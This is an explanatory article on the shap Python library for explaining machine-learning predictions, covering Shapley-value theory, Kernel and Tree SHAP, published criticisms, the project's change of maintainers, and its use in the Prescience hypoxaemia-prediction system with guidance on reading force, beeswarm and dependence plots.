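# The shap library: how Scott Lundberg's package became a standard tool for explaining machine-learning predictions

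## Shapley values and the first release of shap

shap is an open-source Python package for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Such a model turns a set of inputs, called features, into an output: a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk of death, say, or an applicant's income and debts into a probability of default. For a single prediction, shap gives every feature a number that states how far the feature pushed the output up or down. The general name for this is feature attribution. shap takes its numbers from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. Scott Lundberg started the package in 2016 as a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and volunteers maintain it today.

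Some models, such as linear ones, need no such help. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its weights show what each feature does. On large datasets, though, the most accurate models are often deep neural networks or sums of many small decision trees, which even experts struggle to interpret. People who wanted to know why a model had flagged a particular patient often had to choose between a readable model and an accurate one.

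Lundberg worked on this problem with Su-In Lee, who held posts in computer science and genome sciences at Washington. In a short workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they explained a complex model one prediction at a time, where the relation between inputs and output is easier to describe than in the model as a whole. They called their numbers "expectation Shapley values" and linked to a code repository named esvalues. The shap repository was created around the same time, on 22 November 2016 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented a fuller theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They now called the method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and linked to the shap code on the paper's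 first page.

### Dividing the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s for games in which players earn a payoff together, and in which any subset of them, a coalition, would earn some amount by itself. Let the players join one at a time. Each newcomer changes the payoff, by an amount that depends on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is that change, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. With n players, and v(S) for the payoff of coalition S, player i gets

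φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In SHAP the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee illustrated the idea with a deliberately odd sickness score, which is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, while adding it after cough lowers the score from 5 to 2. Fever gets the average of these two changes, ½·5 + ½·(2 − 5) = 1. Cough gets 1 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2.

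The pair asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to divide the credit for this score between the symptoms. Another 52 people divided the prize in a story about three men who answer questions and win $1 for each correct answer by the best scorer. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they win $5. Shapley's rule gives the first man $3, the average of the $5 he adds if he arrives before the second man and the $1 he adds if he arrives after. The second man gets $2 and the third nothing. The human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the two rival methods in the test, LIME and DeepLIFT.

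This is weak evidence. The paper shows only the most common answer in each group. The participants also knew the whole scoring rule before they divided anything, so at best the test shows that Shapley's division seems fair to people who already understand the function. People use shap for functions they do not understand, and the two experiments did not test that case.

### Three properties and a theorem

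The central result of the 2017 paper is mathematical. Lundberg and Lee noticed that several existing methods explain a prediction with the same kind of formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M·z_M

Here M is the number of features, and each z is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is missing. The base value, φ₀, is the output when no feature is known. The paper lists six methods of this form. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network and compares each input with a reference value, and layer-wise relevance propagation is closely related to it. The other three (Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence) already used Shapley's formula, so the paper's new findings concerned the first three.

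The paper then asked for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the attributions sum exactly to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, the attribution of that feature does not fall.

According to the theorem, Shapley values are the only attributions of this form that have all three properties. LIME's designers picked its weights by judgement, so it must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

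The theorem as printed omits a necessary assumption. It builds on a result that Peyton Young proved in 1985, and Young also assumed symmetry, meaning that two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit. The workshop paper had listed symmetry among its assumptions, but the 2017 paper dropped it as redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their model multiplies three features, each equal to 1 in the case being explained and almost always 0 elsewhere. A rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with what it adds has all three of the theorem's properties, yet it gives practically all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem, so the error doesn't affect users of the package.

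### Kernel SHAP

Computing the formula exactly takes too long for most models. Thirty features have more than a billion coalitions. For models of any type the 2017 paper offered Kernel SHAP, which replaces the long sum with a regression:

1. Sample coalitions, that is, random subsets of the features to treat as known.
2. For each coalition, keep the known features at their actual values and fill in the missing ones from background data, a sample of other cases. Run the model on these mixed rows and average the outputs.
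3. Give each coalition a weight that depends on its size.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the averaged output from which features were known. Its coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

For a coalition of s features out of M, the weight is

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one gets 3/(4·1·3) = 1/4, a coalition of two gets 3/(6·2·2) = 1/8, and a coalition of three gets 1/4 again. Small and large coalitions count for most, because they show what a feature does nearly alone or what the model loses when only that feature goes. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero. The software treats these infinite weights as constraints: the regression has to reproduce the base value and the actual prediction exactly.

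For the sickness score, the constraints fix the output at 0 with no symptoms and at 2 with both. The two single-symptom coalitions each have an output of 5 and carry equal weight, so the best fit gives each symptom a coefficient of 1, the same answer as before. The fit also predicts a score of 1 for a patient with fever alone, whose true score is 5. SHAP values divide up one prediction, and they can be a very poor guide to what the model would do if a feature were absent.

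LIME solves the same sort of regression with different weights. In 2016, Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's weights could reverse the direction of an estimated effect on a decision tree that used all ten of its features. They also found that regression needed fewer runs of the model than averaging over randomly chosen orders of arrival.

Linear models need no sampling. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of a feature is w(x − E[x]), its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The paper gives the base value for linear models as the intercept, but local accuracy requires the average output, which is the intercept plus the sum of each weight times its feature's average. The paper also introduced Deep SHAP, a faster approximation for neural networks. Tree SHAP, for tree models, followed in 2018.

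### What "missing" means

A model trained on ten features cannot run on seven, so Step 2 of Kernel SHAP implicitly requires someone to define the model's output "without" the other three. The theorem does not determine this definition, because it takes the payoffs of all the coalitions as given. Different payoffs produce different Shapley values, each set unique for its own game.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the model is f = 10·x₁, and the data also contain a feature x₂ that is an exact copy of x₁ but that the model never uses. Each feature equals 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained. The prediction is 10 and the base value is 5, so there are 5 points to divide between the features.

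| Known features | Output if missing features are filled in independently | Output if missing features are conditioned on the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 |
| x₁ only | 10 | 10 |
| x₂ only | 5 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 10 |
| **SHAP values of x₁ and x₂** | **5 and 0** | **2.5 and 2.5** |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. Filling in x₁ independently means drawing it from the data while ignoring x₂, so the average output stays at 5. Conditioning means using the value of x₂ to fill in x₁, so if the copy is 1, x₁ is also 1 and the output is 10. Researchers call the first kind of SHAP value interventional (or marginal) and the second conditional.

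Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the model's expected output given the known features. Because that expectation is hard to estimate, Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent and fills in the missing ones from the background data. Suppose a model uses one feature and ignores an exact copy of it, and the two together receive a credit of 5. The definition gives the copy 2.5, but Kernel SHAP gives it 0.

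Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the shap code was right and its theoretical definition was wrong. The example above is theirs, apart from the factor of 10, and they called the matter "a causal problem". They argued that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To learn what an input does, one sets it by hand and leaves the others unchanged, and setting x₂ by hand does not change the output of f. Aas, Jullum and Løland had recently developed closer estimates of the conditional values, and Janzing and colleagues warned against such "improvements". Their experiments add less than their argument, because they scored both kinds of value on linear models against the formula w(x − E[x]), which is itself the interventional answer.

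Sundararajan and Najmi were harsher, calling the uniqueness result "meaningless" because there are so many Shapley values to choose from. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional values still gave credit to the seven it did not use. They also found that conditional values estimated directly from the data can give every feature the same credit. This happens when no other row shares any value with the case being explained, because any single feature is then enough to identify the row. They proposed Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from a single reference case. It has a uniqueness theorem that covers the model itself, but someone must choose the reference case.

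Interventional values have a serious fault too. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) called the choice between interventional and conditional values a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Suppose a model's third feature is the product of the first two. Filling it in independently creates rows that could never occur, and the explanation then includes the model's outputs on rows it has learned nothing about. Conditional values avoid impossible rows, but they require a second model of how the features depend on one another, and they change when the list of features changes. Adding another copy, x₃, to the example above lowers the conditional values from 2.5 each to about 1.67 each, although the model is the same.

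Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even when features are independent and the two kinds of value agree. If a model multiplies features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one is a hundred times the size of another. A positive SHAP value also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. For f = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, the SHAP value at x = 1 is +2, but the output is already at its maximum.

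Lundberg and Lee replied with Chen, Janizek and other colleagues in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argued that both kinds of value are sound and that the choice depends on the purpose, and they ran a test for each. The first used a logistic regression that predicted default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set them to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change that comes from setting a feature to its average.

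In the second, more informative test, the team took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they assign credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But even in this test, which was meant to favour conditional values, interventional values did about as well when the team used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. Chen and colleagues recommended staying true to the model in most applications.

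Later writers have largely kept this division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) assigns interventional values to debugging and to questions about how a model works, and conditional values to questions about what a feature predicts in the observed data. Usage is less settled. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of Tree SHAP and much of the new methodological work use interventional values by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one. Readers of a paper that reports "SHAP values" therefore still have to check which kind it uses.

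### The objection from logic

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) made a separate criticism that does not depend on correlated features. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, however the other features vary. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with every combination of inputs equally likely. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one for at least one input. Across all the functions, this happened for about 10% of individual inputs. They concluded that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations.

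*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) gives the clearest case. A model has two binary features. If the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the output, but its SHAP value is 0 and the second feature's is 0.25.

The average output is 0.75, and the prediction is 1. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it after the second lowers it by 0.25, so the two effects cancel and the feature's SHAP value is zero. SHAP values account for the difference between a prediction and the average, not for what guarantees the prediction. The example refutes the common reading that a SHAP value of zero marks a feature the model did not need. It is a weaker objection to using the values to divide the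 0.25 difference between the average and the prediction.

The critics have since kept Shapley's formula but changed the payoffs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set a coalition's payoff to 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, the first feature now gets 1 and the second gets 0. They compared their software, nuSHAP, with shap on eleven datasets, measuring how much the two rankings of the top features overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They reported "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed, with an average overlap of 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.0 on images of handwritten digits.

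## Tree SHAP, the later explainers and the change of maintainers

Kernel SHAP can explain any model, but it has to run the model many times for each prediction, and its estimates vary with the coalitions it samples. Lundberg and Lee developed a method that avoids both problems for models built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds an output. Gradient-boosted trees, which are among the most popular models for data in tables, add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

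XGBoost and other packages for training tree ensembles already gave users scores for the importance of each feature. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued that these scores can mislead and proposed a fast algorithm, Tree SHAP, to replace them. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) published a fuller version, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

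### Why the older scores mislead

The argument uses two small models of disease risk. Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. Its tree splits on fever first. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. Equal numbers of patients have both symptoms, only a fever, only a cough, and neither. Model B relies more on cough than model A does.

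The only earlier method that scored single predictions of a tree came from a blog post by Ando Saabas. The method follows a patient down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output. In model A the average is 20 for all patients, 40 for those with a fever and 80 for those with both a fever and a cough, so a patient with both gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough. In model B the average is 25 for all patients, 50 for those with a cough and 90 for those with both, so the same patient gets 25 for cough and 40 for fever. Cough gets less credit in model B than in model A, although model B relies on it more.

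SHAP averages over both orders. In model A, each symptom gets 30. In model B, cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes after fever, so it gets 35. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues later observed in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that the Saabas method does the same calculation as SHAP, but only for the order of the questions in the tree. It therefore gives too much credit to questions near the leaves.

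Common scores for a whole dataset have the same fault. "Gain" adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the model's squared error, and the split count is simply the number of those splits. (Both trees ask their second question in both branches.)

| Score for cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas, patient with both symptoms | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP value, same patient | 30 | 35 |
| Gain, whole dataset | 800 | 625 |
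| Split count | 2 | 1 |
| Average size of SHAP value, whole dataset | 20 | 25 |

Permutation importance, another common score, passes this test but can't explain a single prediction. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows.

Lundberg and colleagues also ran a practical test on a model that scored the sentiment of tweets about airlines. For each of 2,928 tweets, they took the feature with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with one from a random tweet. The sentiment scores rose most when they used SHAP values to choose the feature. The result is useful but unsurprising, because replacing a feature's value with a random one is close to how SHAP itself treats a missing feature.

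### How Tree SHAP works

Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, D the greatest depth of any tree (the most questions on any route) and M the number of features. There are 2^M coalitions. The calculation of the output for one coalition starts at the top of each tree. If a question concerns a known feature, the calculation follows the patient's answer. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Doing this for every coalition takes on the order of TL2^M steps, written O(TL2^M). For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, that is about 10^36 steps.

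Tree SHAP goes through each tree once, tracking the share of coalitions of each size that reaches each leaf. This is enough because Shapley's formula weights a coalition only by its size, and because a leaf depends only on the features along the route to it, of which there are at most D. The algorithm updates these shares at each question. Coalitions that include the new feature grow by one and continue only down the branch that matches the patient's answer. Coalitions that leave it out stay the same size and are divided between the branches in proportion to the training cases that took each one. At the leaf, the algorithm removes the features one at a time to calculate what each contributed.

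In model A, only the leaf with an output of 80 matters. Fever can join either an empty coalition or one that contains cough, and each case has a weight of ½. The share of patients who get past the cough question is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second, which averages to ¾. Knowing that the patient has a fever raises the share that gets past the fever question from ½ to 1, an increase of ½. Fever's SHAP value is therefore 80 × ¾ × ½ = 30.

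Each leaf has up to D features to take out, and each removal takes up to D steps, so the total running time is O(TLD²). For the model above, this is about 10^8 steps instead of 10^36. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining an XGBoost model of that size took 0.08 seconds. The algorithm doesn't sample, so it gives the same answer every time. Lundberg and colleagues also merged it into XGBoost and LightGBM, another package for boosted trees, so users of either can get SHAP values without installing shap.

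### Two kinds of tree explanation

The shap library's explainer for trees, TreeExplainer, has two modes that treat missing features differently. The first, tree traversal, is the algorithm just described, and it needs no data beyond the counts of training cases stored in the model. The second uses background data to compute interventional values.

Lundberg and colleagues presented tree traversal as a way to estimate conditional values, but the estimate can be poor when features are correlated. Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% only a cough. The model again outputs 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 32, so the explanation for a patient with both symptoms divides 48 points between them. The symptoms play identical roles in the model and the data, and each gets 24 points under both conditional and interventional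 values. Tree traversal instead gives 36 to the symptom the tree splits on first and 12 to the other.

The reason lies in the training counts. If the tree splits on fever first, knowing that the patient has a fever leads to a branch where 80% also have a cough, so the expected output is 64. If only the cough is known, each fever branch gets half the weight, and the expected output is 40. A tree that computed the same function but split on cough first would get the opposite explanation. Changing the model so that cough moved from the first split to the second could therefore cut its credit even if the model relied on cough slightly more, which is the fault that Lundberg and colleagues found in Saabas's method. Their theorem still holds for any fixed set of payoffs, but here the payoffs depend on the layout of the tree.

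The background-data mode avoids this problem. It sends the patient and one background case down the tree together. Where both would take the same branch, it follows that branch. Where they differ, it follows both and records which features come from the patient. It repeats this for every background case and averages the results. With R background cases the running time is O(TRL), and SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 cases. *Explainable AI for Trees* described the algorithm in 2019, but *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gave the first complete proof that it works. The drawback, which Kumar and colleagues described, is that mixing two cases can create patients who could not exist.

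In 2019 the default was tree traversal. SHAP's documentation later listed the interventional mode as the default, with traversal as the fallback when the user supplied no data. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the default has been "auto", which makes this rule explicit by using the interventional mode when the user supplies background data and traversal otherwise. Two analysts can therefore get different SHAP values from the same model because only one of them passed in a dataset.

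The units of SHAP values can also cause confusion. For an XGBoost model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, TreeExplainer by default explains the logarithm of the odds, so a SHAP value of 0.1 does not mean that a feature added ten percentage points to the predicted probability. TreeExplainer can explain the probability instead, or the model's error on each case, but only in its interventional mode.

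### Interaction values

A single number per feature hides whether the feature acted alone or together with others. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues added SHAP interaction values, which give a number to every pair of features. For features i and j,

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!) ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out both. The second bracket is what the two features add together beyond what each adds separately. The 2 in the first bracket splits this between Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ. Whatever remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting its interactions is its main effect.

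In the original model A, with its equal groups of patients, the second bracket is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each symptom gets 10 from the interaction, and the other 20 points of its SHAP value of 30 are its main effect. In model B the interaction is the same, but cough's main effect is 25. The calculation correctly assigns the 10-point bonus for cough to cough alone. The bonus raises cough's main effect by only 5 because half of all patients have a cough, so the average prediction already includes the other 5 points.

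To compute these interaction values, TreeExplainer runs Tree SHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature known and once with it missing, which multiplies the running time by about M, the number of features. This is still much faster than sampling. For one dataset of kidney patients with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time to produce accurate values.

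### Neural networks, text and images

Tree SHAP relies on the structure of trees, so other models need other shortcuts. For neural networks, shap has two.

The Deep explainer builds on DeepLIFT, which works back through a network one layer at a time and gives results that depend heavily on the reference input. The explainer repeats this calculation for many background cases and averages the results, so that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It treats features as independent, and chaining the results for separate layers only approximates the SHAP values of the whole network. It also needs a rule for every type of layer, and contributors were still adding rules in October 2025, when version 0.49 gained support for a simple PyTorch layer that reshapes its input. The explainer therefore suits networks made of standard parts in TensorFlow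 or PyTorch, the two main packages for building them.

The Gradient explainer works without such rules, but the model's output must change smoothly enough to have a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. In a method called expected gradients, the explainer picks a random background case x′ and a random point on the straight line from x′ to the case x. It multiplies each feature's gradient at that point by the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ, then averages the results over many such draws. According to Captum, a PyTorch library with a similar method, this approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation simply adds up their effects.

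SHAP values and expected gradients can differ even with a single background case. For f = x₁²·x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a background case of zeros, the output is 0 unless both features are known, so the SHAP values are ½ each. Expected gradients increase both features together in small steps and give ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂. Both answers add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

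The Partition explainer works for any model and is based on the Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. The user supplies a hierarchy of features, such as words within phrases or small patches within larger areas of an image. The explainer divides the credit between the largest groups, then within each group, and so on down the hierarchy. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all three words of "not very good" are present and 0 otherwise. Shapley's rule gives each word ⅓. If the hierarchy puts "very good" in one group, "not" gets ½ and the other two words get ¼ each.

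With a balanced hierarchy, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each one. This makes exact Owen values feasible for inputs with far too many coalitions for Shapley's formula. Grouping also helps with correlated features, because a group's total credit does not depend on how the model behaves when the explainer splits the group. The method assumes that the hierarchy is sensible, and a different hierarchy can give different credit for the same prediction. According to SHAP's tutorial *Partition explainer*, the explainer often assigns credit to a group as a whole. That is fine for a phrase or a patch of an image, but less useful for a table whose columns mean different things.

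### One interface for all of them

By 2020 users had to know which of these explainers fitted their model. Version 0.36, released on 27 August 2020, introduced a single object, shap.Explainer, that chooses a method based on the model and the data. For text and images it uses the Partition explainer. For tabular data and a model with no specialised explainer, it tries every coalition of features if there are few, and otherwise averages over random orders of revealing them.

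The same release moved the treatment of missing features into separate components called maskers. Users could now choose what "missing" means, a question that had divided the theorists, without changing the algorithm. The release also renamed the plots. The summary plot, a chart of SHAP values for a whole dataset, became the beeswarm plot. Lundberg's team kept the old interface working and labelled the new one a beta version.

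### New maintainers

SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list 19 releases in 2019, three in 2020, four in 2021 and one in 2022. Version 0.41 came out on 16 June 2022, and version 0.42 followed nearly thirteen months later, on 6 July 2023. The notes give no reason for the gap.

Meanwhile, the packages that shap depends on kept changing. A GitHub user named dsgibbons started a community fork, a separate copy of the code where volunteers could make repairs. They added support for Python 3.11, fixed failing tests and dealt with changes in NumPy, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. Someone else published another fork, shaperone, on 1 June 2023 to fix open issues. Version 0.42 merged the community fork back into shap, and several of the fork's contributors, including the users connortann and thatlittleboy, later did much of the work on the main package. The code has moved from Lundberg's personal GitHub account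 to its own account.

In March 2024 the new team asked for more maintainers in the release notes for version 0.45. By September of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / shap / shap issue stats*, the average time to close an issue was almost three years over the life of the project but 25 days over the previous twelve months. If the 25-day figure covers only issues opened in those twelve months, the comparison overstates the improvement, because none of those issues could have taken three years to close. But the amount of work had clearly grown, since 252 of the project's 406 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) dated from the same twelve months.

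Progress since then has been uneven. SHAP's *Contributing guidelines* describe a release every month or two, but more than eight months passed between versions 0.46 and 0.47. The work also depends on few people. A volunteer with the username CloseChoice wrote nine of the 17 changes listed for version 0.51, in March 2026, and Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote three. The guidelines now accept AI-written code if contributors disclose it and understand every line, because the maintainers have to look after it once it is in the package.

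Version 0.52, released on 28 May 2026, had 32 first-time contributors. It included a rewrite of the layer that connects shap's Python code to its faster C++ code, which the release notes credit to two volunteers, including CloseChoice, and to Anthropic's AI model Claude. It also fixed a bug in the version of TreeExplainer that runs on graphics processors, which could send cases with missing data down a different branch from the one the original XGBoost model used. In March 2025, version 0.47.1 had fixed incorrect SHAP values for missing data in some scikit-learn tree models. TreeExplainer can check that its values add up to the model's output. This catches many such errors, but not those in which the total is correct and is divided wrongly among the features.

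## Use in medicine and how to read the plots

While Lundberg and Lee were developing SHAP, they were also building a prediction system for operating theatres. The anaesthesiologists they consulted told them that a prediction was not enough without the reasons for it. The system, Prescience, predicts hypoxaemia, a drop in blood oxygen that can lead to infections, abnormal heart rhythms and cardiac arrest. Standard monitors show such a drop only once it has begun.

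### Prescience

In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) used the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. They trained two gradient-boosted tree models to predict hypoxaemia, which they defined as an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower. Before an operation, the first model estimates the risk of hypoxaemia at any point during it. The second, trained on about 8 million moments in past operations, uses 3,905 features to estimate the risk over the next five minutes.

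To test Prescience, five anaesthesiologists looked at recorded operations on a web page and estimated each patient's risk relative to normal. They made 198 predictions about whole operations and 523 about the next five minutes. Each doctor saw Prescience's prediction and explanation for about half of the cases and only the patient's data for the rest.

The team scored the answers using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than a case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

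| Who made the prediction | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthesiologists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with help, but the test can't show that the explanations helped them. No group saw the prediction without its explanation, so the doctors may simply have moved their estimates towards those of a better predictor. They also did slightly worse than Prescience alone, and when they disagreed with its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

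The choice of cases also limits the result. About a third of the five-minute cases ended in hypoxaemia, far more than in ordinary surgery. This does not distort the AUC, but it makes it hard to tell how many false alarms a doctor would face for each correct warning. The team also left out borderline cases by counting a drop only if the patient's saturation had been at least 95% for ten minutes beforehand.

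The best-known figure from the project is an extrapolation. Lundberg and colleagues assumed that doctors currently anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events and calculated that they might anticipate 30% with Prescience. Across 30 million operations a year in the United States, they estimated that doctors would anticipate 2.4 million more events. That implies about 16 million events a year, or roughly one for every two operations. The experiment did not measure the 15% rate or whether doctors prevented any events.

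Prescience was not in clinical use when the final paper came out in October 2018. The University of Washington (2018) said the system "isn't quite ready to be in operating rooms yet" and that the team still planned to improve its interface. The team also called for trials during live operations. Later research on the same problem has also relied on past records. One example is *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model for children.

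### Reading one prediction: the force plot

Prescience's display was an early form of the force plot, a chart of one prediction in which features push the output up or down from the base value. In the team's main example, the patient is 57 years old and has a body mass index (BMI) of 34. The odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the typical odds. The display breaks this down into four parts:

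| Factor | Multiplies the odds by | SHAP value (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| High BMI | 1.9 | +0.64 |
| Low tidal volume (gas exhaled per breath) | 1.4 | +0.34 |
| All other factors | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| Normal pulse | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| **Total** | **2.4** | **+0.87** |

The SHAP values here add up on the scale of log odds, so their effects on the odds multiply. The plot is read from the base value, which stands for a typical patient. Each bar that raises the risk shifts the total right by the bar's length, and each bar that lowers the risk shifts it left. The end point is the prediction. The bars were purple and green in Prescience, while shap's force plot uses red for features that raise the output and blue for those that lower it.

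Odds of 2.4 times the typical level mean about 2.4 times the risk only when the typical risk is low. If the typical risk is 1%, this patient's risk is about 2.4%. If the typical risk is 30%, the patient's risk is about 51%, not 72%.

The model used several features for each monitor, such as averages over different periods. To make the display readable, the team combined these features so that each measurement got one bar, and labelled only the largest bars.

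The team showed a whole operation by turning each force plot on its side and stacking the plots in order of time. In one recording, the predicted risk jumps as the band for tidal volume widens, because the patient had begun to exhale less with each breath. The patient's blood oxygen then fell to the level the team counted as hypoxaemia. This example illustrates the plot well, but it is a single case that the team picked.

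### Reading a whole dataset: beeswarm and dependence plots

A force plot explains the prediction for one patient. For an overview of a model, many people use a bar chart that ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings "makeshift" because they turn a method for explaining single predictions into a summary of the whole model.

A small effect on many people can look the same in the bar chart as a large effect on a few. Suppose a model adds 10 points to a risk score for an abnormality found in 1% of people, and 0.4 points for a trait found in half of them. If the features are independent, the abnormality has a SHAP value of +9.9 for people who have it and −0.1 for everyone else. The trait has a value of +0.2 for people who have it and −0.2 for everyone else. Ignoring sign, the average value is about 0.2 for both features, so their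 bars are almost equally long.

A beeswarm plot distinguishes these cases. Each feature has a row with one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that person, and its colour shows whether the person's value for that feature is high or low. Dots that would overlap are stacked, so the row is thicker where many people have similar SHAP values. In the example, the trait would form two clumps close to zero, while the abnormality would form one large clump near zero and a few dots far to the right.

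Lundberg and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they introduced TreeExplainer. They used a health survey that examined Americans between 1971 and 1974 and a follow-up study that recorded who had died by 1992. The data covered 79 features of 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had died. In the beeswarm plot of their mortality model, many medical tests had long tails to the right. These tests ranked low in average importance, but abnormal results greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. There were no comparable tails to the left, and the team concluded that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

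A dependence plot shows a single feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, again with one dot per person. In the mortality model, the plot for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) shows where the predicted risk begins to climb. The dots also spread out vertically. Many people had a reading of 180, but it raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

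With interventional SHAP values, this spread means that the feature's effect on the model's prediction depends on other features. If the model added up separate effects, everyone with a reading of 180 would get the same SHAP value for that reading. Conditional SHAP values and those computed by tree traversal can also show a spread because features are correlated.

The interaction values described earlier can separate some of these effects. For the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues plotted the interaction between age and sex. Men had a higher predicted risk than women at every age, but the gap was widest at about age 60, a pattern the beeswarm plot did not show.

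### Watching a model after release

Hospitals change after a model goes into use, and so do the data it receives. People who monitor models usually track the overall error. Lundberg and colleagues proposed a monitoring plot that divides the error among the features and follows each feature's share over time. In this plot, a feature's SHAP value is negative when the feature made the prediction more accurate and positive when it made the prediction less accurate.

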